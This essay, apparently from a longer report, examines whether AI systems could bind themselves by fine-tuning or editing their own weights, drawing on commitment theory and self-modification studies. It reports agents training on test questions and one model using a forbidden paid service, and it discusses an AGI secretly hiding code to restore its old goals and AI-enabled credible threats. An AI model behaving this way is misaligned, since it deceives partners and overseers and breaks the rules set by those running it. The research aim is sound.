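# How binding is an AI's change to its own weights? The durability and precision of fine-tuning and model edits

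## What would it mean for an AI to bind itself by changing its own weights?

Self-binding means changing oneself now in a way that limits one's later choices. People seldom manage this directly. Instead, they change their circumstances by signing contracts, paying deposits or giving their car keys to a friend. An artificial intelligence (AI) that runs on a neural network might have a more direct way, because stored numbers, called weights, determine how it behaves, and software can change them. If such a change lasted, other parties would have reason to believe the AI's promises and threats. Whether it would last depends on how neural networks learn and forget, and researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on that, mostly while working on other problems.

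### Why it can pay to have fewer options

The theory of commitment grew out of economics and Cold War strategy, and the economist Thomas Schelling did the most to found it. Its standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road. Whoever swerves first loses, and if neither swerves they crash. Suppose one driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the other driver watches. She can no longer swerve, so he must either swerve or crash. He swerves, and she wins because she gave up an option that he still had.

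Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, works through a crisis with the same structure. Each side can escalate or hold back. A side that escalates alone gains 1 and its opponent loses 1; if both escalate, each loses 5; if neither does, nothing changes. When both sides are free to choose, Slantchev thinks the reasonable prediction is that each escalates one time in five, for an average result of −0.2 each. Then he lets one side begin by destroying its own means of backing down. The opponent now loses 5 by escalating and 1 by giving way, so it gives way and the first side gains 1. The first side gains only because it has changed the opponent's calculation, since it is no stronger and a clash would hurt it as much as before.

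The same logic works in peacetime. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer can say he will pay no more than $16,000, but a seller who knows how much he values the house will expect him to give in. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so his claim that he will not go above $16,000 is now true. Schelling also notes that the seller could get around the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it.

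The bet turns the buyer's announcement into a commitment. A commitment removes the option to do otherwise, or makes it too unattractive to choose. It is credible when others have good reason to expect the promised or threatened act. "Saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true," Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment*, about American assurances that the United States would fight for its allies. Even a true statement may not be believed. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that the cooperative game theory of the 1950s had assumed such problems away, and that Schelling's questions about how people commit themselves helped push the field towards studying them.

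In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling retells an episode from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists walks past the London police unharmed, carrying nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeping one hand on the detonator. The chemist says the explosive alone would not protect him, and that the police hold off because they believe he has the character to use it. Schelling grants that such a character is worth having in a confrontation, but he remarks that changing one's character is not easy. He recommends that governments arrange their circumstances instead, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. An AI that could rewrite its own dispositions (its stable tendencies to act in certain ways in certain kinds of situations) would have the option Schelling set aside, because it could make itself into an agent that does not retreat even when retreat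 is possible.

### What there is to change inside a neural network

The language models behind today's chatbots and software agents are neural networks, which use a long series of multiplications and additions to turn a text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The numbers a network multiplies by are its weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Programmers write the code that carries out the arithmetic, but this code contains nothing about honesty, bargaining or revenge. The model's behavior in those matters comes from its weights and the text it is given.

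Training sets a network's weights. The training program shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have brought the output closer. It then moves all the weights a tiny step in the better direction and goes on to the next example. Pretraining is a model's first and longest training, on a vast collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data. Companies use it to make models follow instructions, and they use safety fine-tuning to make them refuse harmful requests or act on stated values. An agent that wanted to bind itself could in principle fine-tune itself on a few thousand examples in which an agent like itself keeps a certain kind of promise even though doing so leaves it worse off.

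LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that adjusts far fewer numbers than ordinary fine-tuning. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen table *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA* while training adjusts only *B* and *A*. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables of width 8 hold 65,536 between them, which is 1/256 as many. The addition stays in a separate file until somebody merges it into *W*. This matters for commitment because removing the file before then restores the old model exactly.

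A model edit is a calculated change to chosen weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour and nothing else. For example, an editor might want a model to name a different person as the head of a company. The editor finds a table of weights that contributes heavily to the answer, calculates a change that would produce the new name while disturbing other outputs as little as possible, and updates the table. This doesn't involve adjusting all the weights with many examples.

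A model's tendency to refuse requests for poison recipes depends on a great many weights, many of which the model also uses for chemistry and grammar. No single line in a file contains its goal. Fine-tuning shifts whichever weights bring the output closer to the examples, and whoever runs it finds out what the model has learned mostly by testing it. So an agent that fine-tuned itself to keep promises would not automatically know how far the new tendency reached or what else had changed.

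### The older picture, and Leskelä's doubts about it

Much early writing about AI and commitment imagined a different kind of machine, with a readable program and an explicit utility function, which is a formula that scores every possible outcome. It is almost trivial for such an agent to bind itself. It rewrites the formula so that breaking the promise scores worse than keeping it, and its later decisions follow from the new formula, which other agents can read and check. Work on program equilibrium is based on the same picture. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A program that cooperates only if the other program's text matches its own can safely cooperate with a copy of itself. Agents of this sort might even merge their utility functions and act as one from then on.

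Leskelä reviews these ideas in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how advanced AI systems might make credible commitments to one another. ("Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful systems, none of them dominant.) She thinks the classical approach is a poor fit for machine learning as it has developed. If the systems that matter come from large-scale training, she expects them to be "hacky and opaque", as human brains are, and to have limited insight into each other. They might even understand each other less well than people do, because humans share an evolutionary history that fitted them for social life, while two AI systems trained by different methods may share no such history. Her newest references date from 2020, and the field has since moved to language models, but these are also learned systems, so her doubt applies fully to them.

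Leskelä allows that capable agents might understand the foundations of intelligence better than human researchers do, and might rebuild themselves into something more compact and legible because transparency would win them trading partners. Commitment would then be weak among early AI systems and strong among their successors. But she notes that an inspector who thoroughly examined a rebuilt agent would still have to spend resources making sure it had not secretly arranged something in the outside world beforehand.

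Her other candidates either avoid the need to read the agent's mind or give that task to something better equipped. An arbitrator would be a far more capable system, built jointly by agents that cannot verify each other, which examines each agent and reports whether it means what it says. Building one would be expensive, and nobody knows how much more capable than the agents it would have to be. Leskelä notes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that years of work have mostly failed to explain even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Neural networks are somewhat easier to study than this comparison suggests. Biologists have the worm's wiring diagram but not the strengths of its connections, whereas anyone who has a network's weights can run the network, copy it, and test it in many invented situations, though that falls short of understanding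 it.

Automatic devices remove the intelligent agent from the decision. The Soviet Union is thought to have built nuclear control systems that sensors alone could trigger, and companies spend money on plants that they cannot resell. Outsiders can easily understand such devices, but the devices are inflexible, can activate by mistake, and cannot implement an agreement with many conditions. A trained disposition could in principle cover any situation that the model can recognise, but an outsider cannot see how it works.

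Delegation comes closest to self-modification. A principal sends an agent whose incentives differ from its own, so the agent is genuinely unwilling to concede. Schelling's example is the insurance company, which can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than the motorist it represents because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Leskelä objects that an AI delegate may be as opaque as the AI that sent it, and suggests a partial remedy, which is to train the delegate for one particular negotiation while the other side watches the training. An AI that fine-tunes itself is in effect both principal and delegate, so it could use this remedy too. The other side could observe the training data even if it could not interpret the resulting weights.

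She also expects promises to be easier to make credible than threats. Most ways of proving one's intentions require some effort from the other party, and the target of a threat has every reason not to make that effort. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because anyone who sees them can understand what they will do. A change to billions of weights is much harder to understand, so by her reasoning it should work better for treaties than for extortion.

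### Two tests, and four ways to lose a commitment

Leskelä does not ask how firmly a disposition stays in place after training. For self-binding through weights, that question comes first, and it has two parts. Durability is how well a change survives later training. Precision is how fully a change covers the intended cases while leaving everything else alone. A driver who removes her steering wheel but can refit it in a few seconds has not bound herself, because the change is not durable. An imprecise change may cover too few cases or too many. An AI trained to honour a profit-sharing deal might keep to it when the deal arrives as a written contract but ignore the same terms in a spreadsheet, or it might learn to give way to everyone who asks for money. Even a durable and precise change would not influence other parties unless they could see that it had been made.

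How durable a change has to be depends on who or what might undo it. There are four candidates.

- The agent itself. If it had the tools to make the change, it probably has the tools to reverse it, so a great deal depends on whether the changed agent would want to.
- Its operator, meaning the company or person that runs it. Operators usually keep earlier copies of a model, and can put one back without any training at all. The operator stands where the third party stood in Schelling's house sale: whoever dislikes the commitment can go and bargain with the operator instead.
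- An outsider who has the weights, because the developer published them or because somebody stole them. The outsider can retrain only a copy. That breaks the commitment if the copy acts in the agent's place, or if others cannot tell the two apart.
- Routine updating that aims at something else. A developer trains the model further to improve its programming or its French, with no thought of the earlier promise, and the disposition erodes. The name for this erosion is wash-out.

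Nearly all the evidence on durability and precision comes from changes that people made to models. Developers wanted safer products, attackers and testers wanted to remove safeguards, and other researchers wanted to correct a fact or study a fault they had planted on purpose. Only a small share of the evidence comes from experiments in which a model takes part in its own retraining. A weight update works the same way whoever orders it, so a finding about how quickly further training removes a trained refusal should apply fairly well to a refusal that an agent trained into itself. Findings that depend on the skill, access or motives of the people involved apply less well, since an agent changing its own weights might choose other data and might have its own reasons to protect or reverse the result.

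## How hard to undo must a change be before it works as a commitment?

Later training can alter whatever earlier training changed, so a change to a network's weights is never as final as throwing a steering wheel out of a car window. It therefore matters how hard the change is to undo, and how likely it is to be in place and working when the promise falls due. Game theorists developed much of the relevant theory with human bargainers in mind.

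### A promise to Alice

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) dispute this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that a clever enough AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) might rewrite its own goals for strategic reasons, and they use a game between Alice and an AGI to show why.

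Alice moves first and plays either Nice or Mean. The AGI wants her to play Nice, so it promises her a reward if she does. For illustration, suppose that playing Nice takes 6 points from Alice and gives the AGI 10, and that the reward gives Alice 10 points and takes 3 from the AGI. If she plays Nice and gets the reward, Alice ends up with 4 points and the AGI with 7. If she plays Mean, both get 0. But once Alice has played Nice, the AGI already has its 10 points, and rewarding her would only reduce that to 7. Alice can see this coming, so she plays Mean.

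A threat fails in the same way. Suppose the AGI says it will punish Alice if she plays Mean. Once she has, punishing her would use up resources without changing what she did, so she has no reason to believe the threat.

Miller and his co-authors propose that the AGI visibly change its utility function so that breaking its word in such situations carries a heavy penalty. With the numbers above, any penalty greater than 3 would be enough. The change serves the AGI's old goals, since it leads to 7 instead of 0. They add that an AGI will normally make such a change only if it cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

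A reputation for honesty can sometimes serve the same purpose, but Miller and colleagues argue that the short-term gain from cheating may outweigh the value of that reputation, and that the ability to modify oneself weakens reputation as a restraint. An AGI that had publicly cheated Alice could win back trust by modifying itself, so it has less to lose by cheating.

The paper also notes that the AGI would do even better if others believed it had changed when it had not. It might hide a program that later restores its old goals. Partners will trust it less if they fear this, or if a later modification could easily erase the change. The paper does not say how hard to undo a change must be for partners to trust it.

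### When backing out has a price

Muthoo (2009), in *Commitment Tactics*, calls a commitment "partial" if the bargainer can revoke it, though possibly at some loss. One of his examples, borrowed from Schelling, is a union leadership that persuades its members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2 an hour. The leaders can still accept $1.60, but they might lose their positions for it.

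*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo 1996) describes two players dividing a cake. Each announces the share she wants, and if the two demands add up to more than the whole cake, a player who gets less than she demanded suffers a penalty that grows with the size of her concession. Muthoo resolves such conflicts with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains from an agreement. He proves that, under certain assumptions about the penalties, the game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of demands that neither player would gain by changing alone. In that equilibrium, a player's share is larger when conceding a little more would add more to her penalty. A commitment can therefore improve a bargainer's position even if she could bear the penalty for breaking it.

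Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, gets a similar result without the formula. In his model, players whose demands conflict each choose once whether to stick to their own demand or accept the other's offer. Suppose player 1 incurs a penalty of *k*₁*d* for conceding a share *d*, and player 2 incurs a penalty of *k*₂*d*. Player 1's equilibrium share then lies between *k*₁/(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂) and (1 + *k*₁)/(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂). If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 1, she gets between a third and two thirds of the cake. If *k*₁ rises to 3 while *k*₂ stays at 1, she gets between 60% and 80%. But if *k*₁ and *k*₂ stay equal and become very large, each player's share approaches half, so the advantage comes from finding it harder to back down than the other player does.

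A greedy demand can also backfire in Dutta's model. A larger demand from player 1 strengthens player 2's commitment, because he would have to back down further to accept it and would face a larger penalty for doing so.

In these models both sides know the costs from the start. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the first formal model of such tactics, has the players make their demands before they know what backing down will cost. In the version that Dutta analyses, backing down costs a player either nothing or more than the whole cake is worth. Each player independently draws the high cost with probability *q*, and learns only her own cost, after making her demand. If the demands clash, there is a probability of *q*² that both players draw the high cost, in which case neither can back down and both get nothing.

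Compatible demands would avoid this, but Dutta shows that sensible players never make them with certainty when *q* is below one half. In any peaceful division, the player with the smaller share could demand somewhat more while leaving enough that an opponent who can back down for free would still rather concede. With probability *q*(1 − *q*) she is stuck and her opponent is free to concede, so she gets what she asked for. With probability *q*² both are stuck and she loses a share that was at most half. At *q* = 0.3 these probabilities are 21% and 9%, and a well-chosen increase raises her expected share. In one equilibrium at that value, each side demands 65% of the cake and negotiations collapse 9% of the time.

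Dutta contrasts this with a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which whether an attempted commitment holds depends only on chance, whatever the players have demanded. In that model, both sides demand the entire cake, and some deals fail as a result. Chlass and Miettinen note that when everyone knows the costs and the parties choose whether to revoke, the outcome is efficient and commitment typically affects only who gets what. A trained disposition that later training may erase looks more like the Ellingsen and Miettinen case, because nobody decides that the commitment should fail.

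Caruana and Einav, in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, ask when an intention that a player could still change becomes binding. In their model, players announce the action they will take at a deadline and can change their minds as often as they like before then, at a cost that rises as the deadline approaches. In one example, a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent, a firm already in that market, decides whether to fight it. Each cell lists the incumbent's payoff first.

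| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Incumbent does not fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

Time runs from 0 to 20, and changing an announcement at time *t* lowers a player's payoff by *t*. An entrant that faces a fight gains 10 by withdrawing, so it will withdraw at any time before 10. If the entrant has announced entry and the incumbent has not announced a fight, the incumbent can raise its payoff from 5 to 10 by announcing one, since the entrant will then withdraw, and this is worth doing at any time before 5. The entrant foresees this and stays out from the beginning, so the incumbent gets 12 without preparing to fight.

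In Caruana and Einav's model, how committed a player is depends on how the cost of switching compares with the gain from it. Both firms have the same switching cost, but once they are fighting, the incumbent is more committed because it would gain only 3 by giving way to the entrant, whereas the entrant would gain 10 by leaving. Caruana and Einav prove that in games with two players and two actions each, the outcome doesn't depend on who moves first, provided both can revise their plans often enough. The proof doesn't extend to all games with more players.

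### Two conditions for a binding change

That comparison gives a first condition for an AI that has modified itself. Let *g* be what the agent would gain by reneging and *c* what it would cost to undo the change. Undoing it brings a net gain of *g* − *c*, so an agent that weighs only these two amounts has no reason to undo the change on purpose if

*c* ≥ *g*.

In the Alice game, *g* is 3, the cost of the reward. For a neural network, *c* would include computing time, training data, delay and the risk of damaging other abilities. *g* depends on what the agent values at that moment, so it could be negative if the change has made the agent care about keeping promises (whether a changed agent keeps its new goals is a separate question).

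How hard a change must be to undo depends on how much the agent would gain by breaking its promise. A disposition that costs $500 to remove protects a promise the agent would gain $400 by breaking, but not one it would gain $1 million by breaking. It may not protect even the $400 promise if the agent has made many like it. If a thousand such promises rest on the same disposition and fall due together, one retraining run frees the agent to break them all, and the total gain *g* is $400,000.

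The condition must also hold separately for each party that can undo the change. For an operator with a saved copy of the old model, *c* is close to zero unless a contract or the operator's reputation raises it.

A second condition concerns the other party, who has to decide whether to rely on the promise. Let *b* be what she gains by relying on it if the agent keeps it, *l* what she loses if the agent breaks it, and *p* the probability that the agent keeps it. Her expected result is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*l*. This is at least zero, which is what she gets by not relying on the promise, when

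*p* ≥ *l*/(*b* + *l*).

Alice gains 4 if the AGI rewards her and loses 6 if it doesn't, so she needs *p* to be at least 0.6.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the AGI's change has an 80% chance of surviving until the reward is due and that the change, as first made, has a 70% chance of triggering correctly in a case like Alice's. Either probability alone would be enough for Alice to play Nice, but the chance that the change both survives and triggers correctly is only 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Her expected result from playing Nice is then 0.56 × 4 − 0.44 × 6 = −0.4, so she plays Mean. Because the two probabilities multiply, a change that is fairly durable and fairly precise can still be useless as a commitment.

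The multiplication assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent, which is not a safe assumption for a neural network. A disposition trained on too few kinds of example might both miss Alice's case and fade sooner. If the failures tended to occur in the same cases, *p* could be as high as 0.7, and Alice would play Nice, whereas *p* would be 0.5 if they never occurred together. Alice must also consider that the AGI may never have made the change or may have hidden a way to reverse it, which lowers *p* further.

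The AGI could respond by offering a larger reward. If Alice valued it at 12, *b* would be 6, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and the unreliable change would be good enough. But the AGI would also give up more by delivering the larger reward. If that loss rose in proportion, *g* would go from 3 to 3.6, so the change would have to be harder to undo.

A change far too unreliable to support the promise to Alice could still support a severe threat, as long as it rarely triggered against people who had complied. Someone threatened with a harm *h* unless she gives up *d* has reason to comply when (*p* − *f*)*h* ≥ *d*, where *p* is the probability that the agent would punish refusal and *f* is the probability that it would mistakenly punish compliance. With *h* = 50 and *d* = 6, a gap of 0.12 between *p* and *f* is enough. This counts against Leskelä's expectation that promises will be easier to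 make credible than threats, though her point that targets will avoid verifying a threat still stands.

### The harm that firm commitments can do

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) treats the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use. It would let an AI system credibly promise to erase confidential information, which people can't do because they can't forget at will. It would also help extortionists, since ransomware works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the victim's locked files after payment. With AI-controlled weapons, an attacker could make credible threats that depend on complicated demands, and each side might be tempted to escalate a confrontation, believing the other will give way.

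Both sides may commit themselves. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything below $80 unbearable will probably get its $80 from a flexible opponent, but two such agents will get nothing. Each does better by committing first, so both have a reason to hurry, which makes a badly chosen commitment more likely.

A mistaken commitment is worse the harder it is to reverse. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It deterred attack because it was automatic, but that would also have left little chance to stop it after a false alarm. Hammond and colleagues expect people who use AI agents to make threats to face a similar pressure, since some threats may be credible only if no human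 can intervene. Even a working override may not help. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system in Iraq shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to stop it but trusted the system.

These dangers are a reason to want a commitment that the agent can break, but only at a loss. Suppose the AGI would lose 20 by undoing its change and 3 by giving Alice her reward. In the ordinary case, it would keep its promise. If giving the reward would unexpectedly cause damage that the AGI counts as a loss of 200, it would undo the change and break its word, whereas an irreversible change would force it to cause the damage. Partial durability is better than irreversibility when the loss from undoing the change can be set above any ordinary temptation and below the loss from a disaster, but worse when an opponent can offer the agent more than 20 to defect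 or when the other party has so much to lose that she needs near certainty.

Some bargaining models favour partial commitment even when no disaster threatens. In the market-entry example, an incumbent that had to choose first and irrevocably would choose to fight, and would get 10. With revocable plans it gets 12. (An irrevocable pledge to fight only if the other firm entered would also bring 12, but an AI that trained such a pledge into itself would need the disposition to trigger in the right cases.)

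Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2004), in *Partially revocable commitments in a negotiation with a deadline*, study a seller who pays a penalty for accepting less than the best offer he has already turned down, and who cannot go below a certain floor. After any rejected offer, a final round may suddenly arrive. If the penalty equals the amount conceded, the result depends on whether the floor lets him give up at least half of his earlier position. If it does, there is an equilibrium in which the two sides agree at once and the seller still expects at least half of the total. If it doesn't, and both sides are patient, the seller accepts none of the buyer's offers before the final round, and the delay wastes part of what they were bargaining over. The seller gains from his commitment in both cases. Cunyat (2004), in *The optimal degree of commitment in a negotiation with a deadline*, lets the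 player choose beforehand how firmly to bind himself, and finds that he picks an intermediate degree as long as firmer commitment doesn't cost too much.

The benefits of partial commitment in these models depend on the committed player choosing when to accept the penalty for backing out. Hammond and colleagues call for research on something similar, commitments that agents can renegotiate fairly and openly as circumstances change. Wash-out, the erosion of a disposition during unrelated training, doesn't give the player that choice. The disposition may disappear before an ordinary promise falls due, or it may survive into an emergency in which everyone would want it gone.

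## Can language models already rewrite themselves?

An agent can bind itself through its weights only if it can change them in a direction it chooses. It might do so in three ways. It could write its own training examples and leave the learning to an ordinary training program. It could run a whole training project, collecting the data, choosing the method and testing the result. Or it could skip training and edit its weights directly. Researchers have got each method to work to some extent, but people chose the goal every time, and it was nearly always a better test score.

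### Writing one's own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes a "self-edit", a text that contains training examples or training settings, and a program uses it to fine-tune the model. The approach is based on the idea that students often learn more from making notes than from rereading the textbook.

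SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a short passage and writes a self-edit, which is a list of statements that follow from the passage. The program fine-tunes the model on this material with LoRA, then scores the self-edit by how accurately the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to teach the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, the program tests all five, and the model then trains on the one that helped most. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this.

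Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning on the passages. Fine-tuning on the bare passage raised this only to 33.5%, while fine-tuning on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. The two rounds of reinforcement learning improved the model's notes, and fine-tuning on these gave 47.0%. Fine-tuning on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

In a second experiment, a small model had to solve visual puzzles, and its self-edits contained only training settings: which rotated or mirrored copies of the examples to train on, how fast to learn and for how long. Reinforcement learning raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct solution from 20% to 72.5%. But there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles known to be solvable with good settings.

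Zweiger and colleagues also had the model update itself on a series of passages, one at a time, and kept retesting it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on earlier passages fell gradually as the edits accumulated, but never collapsed. SEAL's scoring doesn't penalise forgetting, so this result is a baseline, and better methods might do well. But it means an agent could gradually undo its own promise just by teaching itself new facts.

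*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL. The model still proposes edits, but the gate measures how much each would disturb earlier learning and rejects or scales down those that would disturb it too much. An agent could add tests of its promise to such a gate, but whoever controls the gate could remove them.

### Running a whole training project

SEAL's designers built the training program, and the model supplied only its inputs. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) left the whole job to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a benchmark (a standard test with a numerical score), internet access, and ten hours on one H100, a processor made for AI work. It got no starter code or training data. The study used four pretrained models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven benchmarks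 covering mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correct commands for other software), creative writing and health advice.

The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, raised the pretrained models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that their developers had fine-tuned for general use scored 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain was superficial, because pretrained models often get an answer right but format it wrongly. Rank and colleagues raised the pretrained models' score to 18.1% without any training, by adding a few worked examples to the prompt.

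Agents did much better on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own fine-tuned version. The agent only had to improve function calling, while Google needed a model that was good at many things. This is mildly encouraging for self-binding, since a promise is also a narrow target.

Nearly all the agents relied on fine-tuning with examples, and some nearly always used LoRA. A promise made with LoRA would be easy to delete until the agent merged the LoRA file into the weights.

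Some agents broke the rules. An automated judge flagged Opus 4.6 twelve times in 84 runs, mostly for training on test questions. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text available to the model. A rule stored in the weights could not be lost this way, which is one reason an agent might store its commitments there.

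Scores have risen since. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, while the best agent in the version of *PostTrainBench* presented at ICML 2026 scored 27.9%. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 human-written procedures for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records, and its average score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. So the agents had lacked some routine know-how that people can write down.

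Choosing what to try is a separate skill. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-weight model to propose changes to the design or training of other language models. Testing every proposal made during its training would have cost more than $16 million, so a second model predicted how well each would work. The researchers periodically tested some of the most promising proposals and gave the second model the results. On tasks not included in the first model's training, its proposals for ordinary language models brought more than twice the average improvement of those from GPT-6-sol, a leading OpenAI model. Without the periodic tests, the second model's rankings eventually became worse than random. An agent that trained itself to be trustworthy might go wrong in the same way if it relied on its own predictions of how trustworthy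 each version would be.

These agents all worked on other models, most of them far smaller, rather than on themselves. The same methods should apply to an agent's own weights if it has access to them and to enough hardware, but the developers of the strongest models don't release the weights.

### Writing new values into the weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used no training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights that anyone can download, access to its own weights and asked it to improve at competition mathematics.

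At the start of a session, the model receives its own graded answers to 256 practice problems. In the session that led to its first submitted edit, 80.5% of the answers hit the length limit before finishing, and 96% of the finished ones were right. The model then works in turns, and on each turn it can do one of three things. It can run Python code that reads its weights or replaces some of them. It can have the network answer practice problems with the old weights, the new ones or both. Or it can look at its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. A session allows 20 runs of the network and 200 runs of code, and lasts about three hours.

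The software blocks gradients (the calculations ordinary training uses to decide which way to move each weight) and the programs that apply them. Every new value therefore has to come from the model's own reasoning or from a rule the model has written. The software also blocks a few shortcuts, such as multiplying a whole table of weights by one number.

To find out whether an edit helps, the model runs a paired test. The old and the new weights answer the same problems *n* times each, with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix the element of chance in the model's choice of words). For each problem *i*, the software calculates

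*dᵢ* = (right answers with the new weights − right answers with the old weights) / *n*

and the average of *dᵢ* over all the problems is the estimated effect of the edit. In one test on 39 problems with three answers each, the new weights got 14 answers right that the old ones got wrong, and the reverse happened 4 times. The estimated effect was 10/117, or 8.5 percentage points.

The edit in that test had the form

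*W* ← *W* − *αuuᵀW*.

Here *W* is a table of weights that a layer uses to add to the hidden state, and *u* is a direction in the space of possible hidden states. The product *uuᵀW* is the part of the layer's output that points along *u*, and the edit removes a fraction *α* of that part. With *α* = 0.05, a layer that would have added 10 units along *u* now adds 9.5, and the rest of its output stays the same. To find *u*, the model took the difference between its average hidden state at layer 8 for 20 answers it had finished and the average for 20 it had not. It had first tried late layers, where the two kinds of answers differ most, but those edits mostly did harm in its tests. Fan and colleagues then tried the layer-8 edit on 490 new problems with eight answers each, and accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

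They then ran eight more sessions with an extra safeguard. The software tested each proposed edit once on practice problems that the model could not use, and the model then decided whether to submit the edit or withdraw.

| Session | The model's edit | Decision | Change on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the "time-step bias" by 3.0 in 7 layers | Submitted | +0.5 points (could be chance) |
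| 2 | Subtract five times the output along one direction in layer 63 | Submitted | +4.0 points |
| 3, 4, 7 | None kept | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Change the decay rate in one layer | Withdrew after the extra test | – |
| 6 | Change the decay rate in nine layers | Withdrew after the extra test | – |
| 8 | Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | Submitted | +6.6 points |

The best and simplest edit adds the same number to one kind of setting in all 48 of the network's linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model's own explanation, the summary then fades faster and long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The edited model also finished a problem on which the old model had repeated a single sentence 549 times.

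The accuracy of the model in use only ever rose over the eight sessions, as Fan and colleagues stress, but every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, and three independent results would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The individual gains in sessions 2 and 8 are solid, but it is still unknown whether a model can improve itself repeatedly, each time starting from its latest version.

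During a session, the model reasons with its original weights. Its edits affect only the test runs, so the unedited model decides whether to submit an edit. This would suit an agent that wanted to commit itself, because it could study the edited model before handing over to it. But the edit isn't binding until someone installs the new weights and retires the old ones.

Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit and wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model mostly guessed. In each of its 17 paired tests, it solved 40 to 50% of the problems with its original weights and none with the edited ones, but it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model added random noise to some of its layers and tested the result only on problems that it already got wrong, so the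 test could not reveal any harm. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they ran only one complete session of this kind for each smaller model, and the comparison was not quite even. With the same length limit as the others, the 27-billion-weight model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded after the researchers cut the limit to a quarter of that length, which made each test quicker and let it run more of them.

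### Repairing a damaged copy

A second task gave all four model sizes the same conditions. Fan and colleagues copied each model and overwrote eight rows of one table of weights in the copy with very strong noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupted.

The 27-billion-weight model compared the largest weight in each table with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged table and at most 162.3 in the others. The model capped every weight in the damaged table at 15 times the typical size, and did the same in 19 undamaged tables that it had wrongly flagged. The copy's accuracy on new problems rose from zero to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied the cap to the damaged table alone, the copy reached 55.0%. The model had tested its repair only on text, but the repair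 also raised accuracy over six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, against 84.3% for the original. None of the three smaller models repaired its copy.

An agent that can find and reverse a change to its weights without seeing the originals is harder to bind to a commitment. But this fault was unusually easy to spot, because the researchers had to add extreme noise to break the model. Noise less than a third as strong left it about as accurate as before. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, so no single value stands out. A trained disposition would therefore be much harder to find by inspecting the weights, though an agent may not need to find it if it can train against it.

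### What a very small edit changes

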